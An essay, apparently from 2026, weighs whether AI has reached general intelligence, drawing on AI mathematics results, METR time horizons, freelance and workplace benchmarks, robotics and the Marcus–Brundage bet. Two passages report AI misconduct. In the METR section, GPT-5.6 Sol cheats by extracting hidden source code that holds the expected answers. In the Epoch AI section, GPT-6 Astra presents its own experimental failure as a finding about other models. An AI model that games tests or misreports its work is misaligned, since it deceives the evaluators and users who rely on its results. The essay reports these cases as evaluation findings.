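A computer cannot check a claim about living cells in the same way. In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, in which several copies of a language model propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London gave it a question whose answer they had found but not yet published. They asked why certain pieces of DNA turn up in many species of bacteria. These pieces can make the shell of a virus-like particle but not the tail it needs to enter a new cell. The team had found that the pieces take tails from viruses that infect different species, which lets them spread widely.

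Within two days, the system proposed five hypotheses and ranked the team's answer first. New Scientist later reported that the system had access to a 2023 paper in which the team had already reported that the tails are taken from viruses. The system still had to suggest that the tails could come from viruses of other species. People had chosen the question and done all the experiments. Without the team's unpublished results, it would have taken months of laboratory work to learn which of the five hypotheses was right.

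### How much of the condition AI has met

AI has made several revolutionary discoveries in mathematics, if that means solving some of the field's most important problems. Leech and colleagues think at least three of the October results are at the level of a Fields Medal. Tao (2026) signed a declaration and published it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. In it, twenty-five Fields medalists criticize the AI companies' methods but agree that language models can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics.

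A stricter reading requires new concepts that change how people think about a subject, as relativity and the theory of evolution did. It is too early to judge the Riemann proof by this standard. Tao wrote on the day of its release that it appeared to use the full power of modern number theory, and he expected mathematicians to need some time to understand it. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding is the aim of academic mathematics, and that people who lack it cannot work out what they need to know. A proof that nobody understands would add little to mathematics in this sense, although it would still be strong evidence of an ability to find proofs.

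There is less evidence that AI systems consistently outperform leading experts. In February 2026, a contest called First Proof posed ten research problems that experts had solved but not published. The Stack reported that OpenAI's unreleased model may have solved five. The October problems, by contrast, were all ones that experts had failed to solve. A fairer test would give a system and a large group of mathematicians the same open problems and the same year to work on them, then count how many each solved that the other did not.

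*Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026) describes AI's abilities as "extremely jagged", astounding at some tasks and inadequate at others, even within mathematics. Most problems at the frontier remain unsolved despite massive computation. Tao also contrasts AI's success in mathematics with its performance on tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world or have little data. AI has therefore met the first half of the condition in mathematics, at least on the easier reading, but the second half requires a consistency that Tao does not find even in mathematics.

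### Whether a general intelligence would have needed Alpöge

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but says it does not mean that AGI has arrived. Marcus argues that an AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide the whole process, and that current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge.

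This standard is too strict for a system with human-level intelligence. Andrew Wiles had general intelligence even though he needed Richard Taylor's help to repair a gap in his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Hardly anyone could have proved the Riemann hypothesis, even with Alpöge's guidance. A system that could solve such a problem without help would be better at mathematics than every living mathematician, which is closer to superintelligence.

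Marcus is right, though, that the proof is weak evidence of what Claude could have done alone. If the right starting idea is the hardest part, a system given that idea might have a 30% chance of finishing the proof, and a system without it a 0.1% chance. In that case, the success is evidence that Claude is very good at finishing the proof, but almost no evidence of whether it could have found the idea. Reports of the Navier–Stokes result are similarly ambiguous. Quanta Magazine's headline, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), credits AI, but the summary credits "Mathematicians at OpenAI".

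The October results are a better reply to Marcus because most of them came from a single prompt. Tao also reports that, increasingly often, the person prompting the model needs no special expertise. But in all these cases, people had already decided which questions were worth asking. *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) quotes a report in which the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences expects people to remain essential for finding promising questions and providing key ideas. The October results are some evidence against the Academy's view about key ideas, but none of the results described here contradicts its view about questions.

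### Whether success in mathematics carries over

Mathematics is a verifiable domain, meaning a computer can check whether an answer is right. This suits reinforcement learning, because a computer can grade millions of attempted proofs without human help. Tao adds that proofs need no laboratory or equipment, and that models can learn from a large, high-quality mathematical literature. Few other fields have all three advantages, which is partly why AI companies have concentrated on mathematics.

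*Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) offers two possible explanations of the October results. The model may be a real step towards AGI, or it may owe its success to Lean and artificial training data and have no general ability. Marcus complained that OpenAI had not described the model, its training or its procedure, so nobody outside the company could tell which was right. After the Riemann proof, Marcus stressed that Claude had relied on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics in Lean, and that no such resource exists for medicine or business.

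Marcus also compared the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which did not lead to much outside chess. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Buckmaster had made the same comparison about Navier–Stokes, but to convey the importance of the moment. The comparison has a weakness as evidence of narrowness, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the systems in these cases are language models, which also write programs and answer questions about law. The better question is whether the extra training that made them so good at proofs also improved their other abilities.

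Two days before Marcus's post about the Riemann proof, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mocked a related criticism in the ironically titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Some critics have called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without understanding them. The proof is a serious problem for anyone who took the phrase to mean that language models can only repeat what they have read. It does not answer Marcus, who accepts that the result is new but doubts that the ability extends to other fields.

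Eliezer Yudkowsky, who regards the proof mainly as a danger sign, replies more directly that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted by Mowshowitz). That covers much more than mathematics, including computer programs and chip designs. Yudkowsky and Marcus may therefore agree about which fields AI will master soon and disagree mainly about how much human work those fields cover.

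Yudkowsky also points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a test for AI decades in advance. This makes it harder to suspect, as a sceptic could with earlier results, that AI companies were reporting only the famous problems that happened to be easy for machines.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Three explanations of the mathematical results make different predictions. The systems may have general ability, they may be good only in domains where answers can be checked, or people may have supplied the most important ideas.

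| Experiment | General ability | Good only in verifiable domains | People supplied the ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system gets only the statement of a problem | often succeeds | often succeeds | rarely succeeds |
| The system works on problems that no computer can check | does well | does badly | does badly without expert help |
| A model trained on old text looks for a later theory | has some chance | has little chance | has little chance |

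To measure human input, researchers could repeat the work under different conditions. Some copies of the model would get only the problem, others would also get a hint like Alpöge's toy setting, and others would work with a mathematician whose messages the researchers record. If the success rates were 2%, 5% and 60%, most of the credit would belong to the mathematician. Rates of 50%, 55% and 60% would suggest that the model needed little help. The model must not have trained on the solution, so the researchers would need either a version trained before the solution was published or a new problem.

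Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each October result cost $100 to $1,000 in computation. At that rate, testing 100 problems under three conditions, with ten attempts each, would cost between $300,000 and $3 million. First Proof was a partial attempt at such a test. Its rules barred people from helping the models, but OpenAI's researchers prompted theirs during the work and did not keep clear records. They later developed a method that needed no human help, but by late February they had tried it on only one of the proofs.

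Failure rates matter because a company can try many problems and report only its successes. A system with a 0.1% chance of solving any given problem would have a 98% chance of solving at least one of 4,000. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so Marcus was not quite right when he wrote that the company had disclosed nothing about its failures in October.

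| Outcome in the October release | Number of problems | Share of those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Some result published | 372 | 9% |
| Complete solution | about 234 | 6% |
| Result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 4% |

A 6% success rate on open research problems is remarkable and far too high for luck to explain. OpenAI had earlier reported 45%, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on who chooses the problems. Outsiders still need to know how many attempts the model made at each problem. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. It also withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14. Aaronson noted in November that several AI proofs without a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, but no proof with a certificate had.

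To test whether the ability carries over, researchers should give the system that proved the theorems some problems that no computer can check. For example, biologists could describe 100 experiments they are about to run and ask both the system and specialists in the field to predict the results. The developer could not have trained the system on millions of automatically graded examples of this task. If the system scored poorly, comparing it with the specialists would show whether the system was at fault or nobody could have predicted the results. For tasks such as choosing a promising research question, experts could rate proposals without knowing which came from a machine.

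### Models trained on old text

Demis Hassabis has proposed training a model only on text from before 1911 and testing whether it could discover general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. If the researchers wrote the questions carefully, people could not use their knowledge of modern physics to guide the model. Success would also be harder to dismiss as a search for the proof of a known statement, because the model would have to find a new way of thinking about space and time.

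The test could have a precise pass mark. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend starlight, but the answer was only half of what general relativity predicts for light that passes close to the Sun:

angle = 4GM / (c²R)

G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. The formula gives about 1.75 arcseconds. For a model, deriving both numbers from one theory would be a very different achievement from writing a vague sentence about curved space.

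Researchers have trained several models on old text. A group of historians and economists built Ranke-4B, a family of models whose training text ends in different years from 1913 to 1946, to study how people in the past saw the world. These models are far smaller than the leading ones. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a larger model, called talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its training text predates digital computers, but when they gave it a few Python programs as examples, it could write some very simple new ones. In one case, they gave it a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter, and it correctly changed an addition to a subtraction to decode the message.

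Michael Hla tried something closer to Hassabis's test with a small model trained on text from before 1900. Given descriptions of experiments that had led to modern physics, the model sometimes answered that light consists of definite quantities of energy, and suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Both are important ideas from Einstein's work, but the model produced them as isolated statements without a theory behind them. Hla also knew which experiments had turned out to matter, while the physicists of 1900 had to pick them out from many others.

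None of these models came close to deriving general relativity, but this is only weak evidence against general ability. The talkie model had less than a fifth as much training text as Chinchilla, a model from 2022. Even an excellent learning method will fail on the text that survives from before 1911 if it needs trillions of tokens. A success would be much stronger evidence for general ability, as long as no later knowledge had leaked into the training. Leaks are hard to prevent, since an old book may have a modern introduction or the wrong date in a library catalogue. An earlier version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. Modern ideas can also leak in if developers use a modern model to grade an old-text model's answers in later training.

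Researchers can avoid the shortage of text by using a recent model with a known training cutoff. They would disconnect it from the Internet and give it only the observations that scientists had before a discovery made after the cutoff. To keep hindsight out of the questions, they could ask many scientists now for the most puzzling results in their fields, keep the list secret, and give it to a saved copy of the model five years later. By then some of the puzzles would have accepted explanations, and the researchers could count how many of those explanations the model had found.

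## Performance on paid work and physical tasks

Most paid work has no answer that a computer can check. A designer, for example, has to guess what a client will like, collect material from several places and decide when the result is good enough. Some researchers therefore think paid work is a better test of general intelligence than benchmarks. Real tasks can take weeks and come with incomplete instructions, and developers cannot easily produce millions of graded examples of them, as they can with mathematics problems. OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by performance on economically valuable work.

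In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. They give three reasons for the gap. Benchmark-makers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, without comparing either with people. Benchmark-makers also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on benchmarks.

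### How long a task a model can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR hires professionals in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S, to the results:

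chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log2 H − log2 t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals H, the chance is exactly 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two matters as much as going from eight to sixteen. For a model with a horizon of four hours and b = 0.7, the curve gives these chances:

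| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |
| 64 hours | 6% |

This model's 80% horizon is one hour. The four hours are the time a person would need for the tasks, a measure of their difficulty, and the model would usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average over quite different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

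In early 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it could complete tasks that take a person about that long. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports that by November GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

The individual figures are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The model could complete nearly all the tasks in the set. Few of the tasks were very long, and METR had often guessed how long those would take humans. METR (2026) noted in January that few of its tasks were too hard for the newest models, and later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update added much longer and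 more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with more realistic assumptions about the human times. If two experts finish a task in six hours and three others give up, METR records six hours, which understates the task's difficulty. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

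When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes cheated by exploiting flaws in the test environment. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

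### From clean tasks to office work

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can do, though people often read it that way. METR gives several reasons why an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do any eight hours of work. Its tasks come mainly from three technical fields and have clear goals that a program can check. The human completion times come from people new to the project, who are much slower than an experienced employee would be.

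*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use by their own staff. Its figures imply that the 80% horizon on real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The same models' benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of this difference may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The model in the table reaches 94% only on tasks of up to 15 minutes, so its 80% horizon would fall from an hour to 15 minutes. This fourfold drop leaves most of Naam's gap unexplained. Naam also had to estimate the benchmark horizons from Epoch AI's capabilities index, which adds uncertainty. But METR's own follow-up work also suggests a gap, since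 models did substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete entire freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelancing website. They excluded physical work, work whose results take time to appear, and work that their own website could not display. They bought samples of past work from freelancers and added some projects from elsewhere. The final 240 projects include animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

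An AI agent gets the client's written brief and files. Trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues avoided detailed checklists because a design can satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They also kept 230 projects private to prevent contamination.

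| Date | System | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent tested | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November scores from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The Center for AI Safety had improved the harness by mid-2026, so better models explain only part of the gain. Still, the rise from about 6 projects to 99 in thirteen months is hard to explain by memorization, because the briefs are private and each project is different.

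The index does not directly measure the share of paid work that AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to people, which is a large part of many jobs. The index also gives cheap and expensive projects equal weight. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, so an agent that completed only the cheapest half would score 50% but do at most 17% of the work by value.

### Blind comparison with professionals

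Models score much higher on OpenAI's GDPval, which Patwardhan and colleagues described in 2025. Professionals in 44 occupations, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy, wrote tasks based on their own work and completed them. Other professionals then compared each human result with a model's, without knowing which was which.

When OpenAI published GDPval, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83.0% for GPT-5.4. Around the same time, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%.

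The two tests give such different results partly because GDPval's tasks are shorter and mostly end in documents, spreadsheets or slides, which language models produce well. Mazeika and colleagues think GDPval shows that AI can help with many parts of a job, but does not measure whether it can complete a project on its own. A win rate also does not measure how bad the losing results are. A lawyer who wrote better contracts than a colleague 83% of the time would still lose most clients if the other 17% were unusable.

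Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing fields by their share of the economy, because they expect AI's impact to be concentrated in a few fields. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance, and leaves out government and real estate. This choice makes sense for a customer who wants to know where an expensive model is worth the money, but it is a poor way to measure generality because it selects the fields where the best models are most likely to be useful.

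### An employer's standard

Epoch AI tested models on work that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded each output against the requirements they would apply to an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye still consider this a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if a person had submitted it.

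*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November, none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level when analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 met about 82% of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The benchmarks behind the index evidently don't measure something that matters in this kind of work.

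The faults were often failures of judgement. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 was shown many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but produced a cluttered chart. In November, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

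METR found similar weaknesses. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Both organizations are small and specialize in evaluating AI, so their standards may not be typical. The requirement to pass every item is also strict. A model with an 82% chance of meeting each of 20 independent requirements would meet all of them only about 2% of the time. Epoch AI's results are therefore compatible with a model that does most of the work well. The results also leave out a basic chart-making task, which Epoch AI dropped because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt.

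Another test simulates nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and the model must follow an organization's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). This suggests the ability to keep track of a day's work is recent and still rare, even among models that do well on ordinary benchmarks.

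Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that AI can be worse at some tasks and still be improving at them. Todd thinks that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. The Remote Labor Index supports the claim that AI is improving on hard-to-check tasks, since its evaluators judge each project as a whole. It does not show how much of the improvement came from training on mathematics and programming, because developers can also hire professionals to grade design work and train models on those grades.

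### Productivity and slow adoption

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also cite economic evidence against the claim that AGI has arrived, namely the economist Daron Acemoglu's small estimate of AI's effect on productivity. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that companies could profitably hand to AI within ten years (about 4.6%) by the average cost saving on those tasks (about 14.4%).

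0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Multiplying the share of tasks that AI could profitably do by the average saving on each gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade. The calculation is sound if those two numbers are right, but they describe the AI tools of about 2023. If AI could profitably do 20% of tasks and save 30% on each, the same formula would give 6%.

Newer experiments suggest that the savings have grown, at least in programming. In a METR trial from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight. The study compares two models on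 a single task, so it is weak evidence about the whole economy.

Unreliable help may save very little time. Imagine that an employee needs ten hours for a task and three hours to check an AI's version of it, and has to start again if the AI's version is unusable. The expected time is then

3 + (1 − p) × 10 hours

where p is the chance that the AI's work is usable. With p at 20%, the employee spends 11 hours and would have been better off without the AI. At 40%, the total is 9 hours, and at 90% it is only 4. A model can therefore improve a great deal before companies have much reason to use it, and the savings may then come quickly. Hong, Burnham and Bye likewise expect a larger economic impact as models reach the human standard on more tasks.

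Slow adoption is weak evidence about intelligence because it fits both a system that lacks general ability and a generally intelligent one that companies haven't yet learned to use, don't trust with confidential information or can't legally put in charge of anything. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors that already worked. Adoption would be more informative where few of these obstacles exist. For example, a freelancer who makes animations at home needs no licence or manager's approval. If tests showed that an AI could do such projects well for a few dollars, but freelancers still didn't use it after several years, that would be a good reason to doubt the test results.

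### Robots and driving

Yann LeCun has long argued that AI systems lack an understanding of the physical world that even animals have. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table on the first try. AI systems passed the bar exam before any robot could do household chores as readily as a child. LeCun concludes that text does not teach a system how the physical world works, and that it needs an internal model of the world, learned largely from visual data.

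Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, which shows that machines can drive and counters the argument's claim about performance. It doesn't counter the claim about learning, because the taxis' developers needed far more than 20 hours of driving data.

Language models have also begun to control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose models on ten tasks using a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This suggests that language models know something about the physical world, although a simulation leaves out worn joints, slippery floors and many other things that make real robots fail.

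Google DeepMind's announcement *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a test of a more specialized system, in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. At that rate, the robot would fail with about one part in 25. The task was also much narrower than housework, where objects and room layouts differ between homes.

Chen and colleagues' example of Stephen Hawking shows that intelligence does not require a working body. But LeCun's argument concerns what a system understands, and a paralysed person can still explain how to clear a table without breaking the glasses. Researchers could test a model's understanding of physical tasks by giving it a camera and having it guide a volunteer who follows its instructions exactly, for example to repair an unfamiliar bicycle. If the model did as well as a human mechanic giving instructions, its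 trouble with robots would probably come from motor control. If it told the volunteer to remove a wheel that was still bolted on, LeCun's explanation would be more plausible.

### Whether an uneven profile means that something is missing

Like Tao, other observers describe AI's abilities as uneven, or "jagged". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this standard. The definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and, as Mollick acknowledges, most actual jobs.

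Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked the model to launch a business. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the service's first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of business students had done this over a semester. However, he stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business.

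Fable did not notice the problems in its own work when Mollick asked for an enjoyable website based on a famously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game. Fable corrected each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out.

Some unevenness is normal in people too, and a brilliant surgeon who draws badly still counts as generally intelligent. On benchmarks, the differences within one model are fairly small. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra 170 points for mathematics and 164 for software engineering on versions of Epoch AI's index. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the main index.

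If the weaknesses are ordinary variation, they should differ between models, as they do between people. If the models lack a general ability, the same weakness should appear in unrelated tasks and in models from different companies. The evidence fits the second explanation better, because three models failed to recognize flaws in their own work. GPT-6 Astra mistook its own error for a discovery, Fable 5.1 did not see that its chart was cluttered, and Fable 5.2 did not notice that its literature course was dull. But companies train their models in similar ways, so the models could also share several separate weaknesses.

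The models do have some ability to recognize flaws. Fable 5.2 completed 41% of the freelance projects, which it could hardly have done without some sense of what a client would accept. This ability may be a general one that is weaker in the models than in skilled professionals, or it may be a set of separate skills, one for each kind of work. Researchers could find out by training a model to rank research proposals as experts do, then testing whether it had also improved at ranking charts and websites. If it had, judging quality would be at least partly one ability, and training in a few fields could improve it in many. If not, developers might have to teach good judgement one field at a time.

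## Predictions, bets and tests agreed in advance

Each side in the argument about AGI accuses the other of changing the standard after seeing the results. Chen and colleagues complained in *Nature* that sceptics retreat to a new hypothesis after every success. Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that people who claim success have redefined AGI as something easier.

A result can become useless as evidence if people revise their estimates of how likely it was after seeing it. Suppose a sceptic thinks in January that a system would pass a certain test 60% of the time if it had general intelligence and 6% of the time if it did not. A pass in June should multiply the sceptic's odds of general intelligence by ten. But after the pass, the sceptic may decide that the test was easier than it looked and raise the 6% to 45%. The ratio falls to 1.33, and the sceptic hardly has to change position. An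 optimist can explain away a failure in the same way.

A sceptic may have good reason to revise the number, such as finding the test answers in the training data. But outsiders can tell a good reason from an excuse only if the sceptic wrote down the original number before the test, along with what would change it.

### Checking the two charges

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Gary Marcus and Brundage, set out the ten tasks of their bet on December 30, 2024. Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, published their definition of general intelligence in October 2025. These dates don't support Forrester's accusation that Marcus moved the goalposts by judging Astra on the ten tasks instead of the definition.

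An older offer gives the charge more support. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged Musk over a prediction about AGI. Marcus had listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029: follow a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk would have won if AI managed three of them. The 2024 bet drops cooking, adds six tasks, some of them at the level of a Nobel Prize, and requires AI to manage eight of the ten.

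The standard therefore rose between 2022 and 2024, partly because Musk's claims had become stronger. Marcus wrote *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* in response to Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Tasks suited to that claim then became part of a bet about AGI, and Marcus has kept to the same ten tasks since. When he said that an AGI would not have needed a mathematician's guidance to prove the Riemann hypothesis, he was applying a condition already in the bet, which required scientific discoveries "with little or no human involvement".

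The opposite charge, that optimists have lowered the standard, is correct about physical abilities. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recounts that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. A later proposal, the coffee test, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that most of the field adopted narrower definitions as robotics fell behind. Marcus and Brundage also left physical tasks out of their bet so that it would not depend on advances in hardware.

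The charge is less convincing for economic definitions, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe as a recent change. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 that machines should be tested on jobs that people are paid to do. There was also no original standard to lower, because the name AGI did not specify how well a machine had to perform. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) recounts that Shane Legg suggested the name to researchers who needed a title for a book about machines with general abilities. They settled on it in 2002, unaware that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the term in 1997.

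Company executives are easier to criticize. In March 2026, Jensen Huang's criterion for AGI was the ability to build a $1 billion business. In September he gave no criterion. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra's ability to build such a business remains hypothetical until somebody does it. When a reporter asked Greg Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept, according to Huxiu. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) had already argued that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. Dropping a criterion is worse than choosing an easy one, because no result can then count against the claim.

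### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, had recently left OpenAI when he made the bet. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. These odds are fair only if AI has a 10/11 (about 91%) chance of succeeding.

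They agree that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI has become general. The tasks must not require ten completely separate systems, though some tailoring is allowed. Each task may use up to roughly $1 million of computation and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel that both men accept will decide.

| Task | Closest evidence by December 2026 | What the judges would have to decide |
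|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh and explain the plot | models can answer questions about video | how to test whether a model knows when to laugh |
| 2. Read new novels and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | models can take in a whole novel at once | how many mistakes "reliably" allows |
| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | models write them fluently | whether they match those in the New York Times |
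| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 | whether simple turn-based games are enough |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | high win rates for professional documents in GDPval | how many briefs in a row must be free of invented cases |
| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | the verified Lean code for the Riemann proof | whether a proof counts as a program |
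| 7. Write Pulitzer-level fiction and non-fiction almost unaided | fluent drafts | who can say what would deserve a prize |
| 8. Write Oscar-level screenplays almost unaided | fluent drafts | the same |
| 9. Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries almost unaided | the mathematical results of 2026 | whether they count as science and change a paradigm |
| 10. Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Astra's Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof | whether it works in every field of mathematics |

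On the day GPT-6 Astra was released, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten tasks. He is a party to the bet, and the panel may disagree. Tasks 4 and 10 are the most likely to have been achieved already. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games efficiently, but those games have no time pressure and take place on a small grid, while "almost any new video game" includes fast three-dimensional ones.

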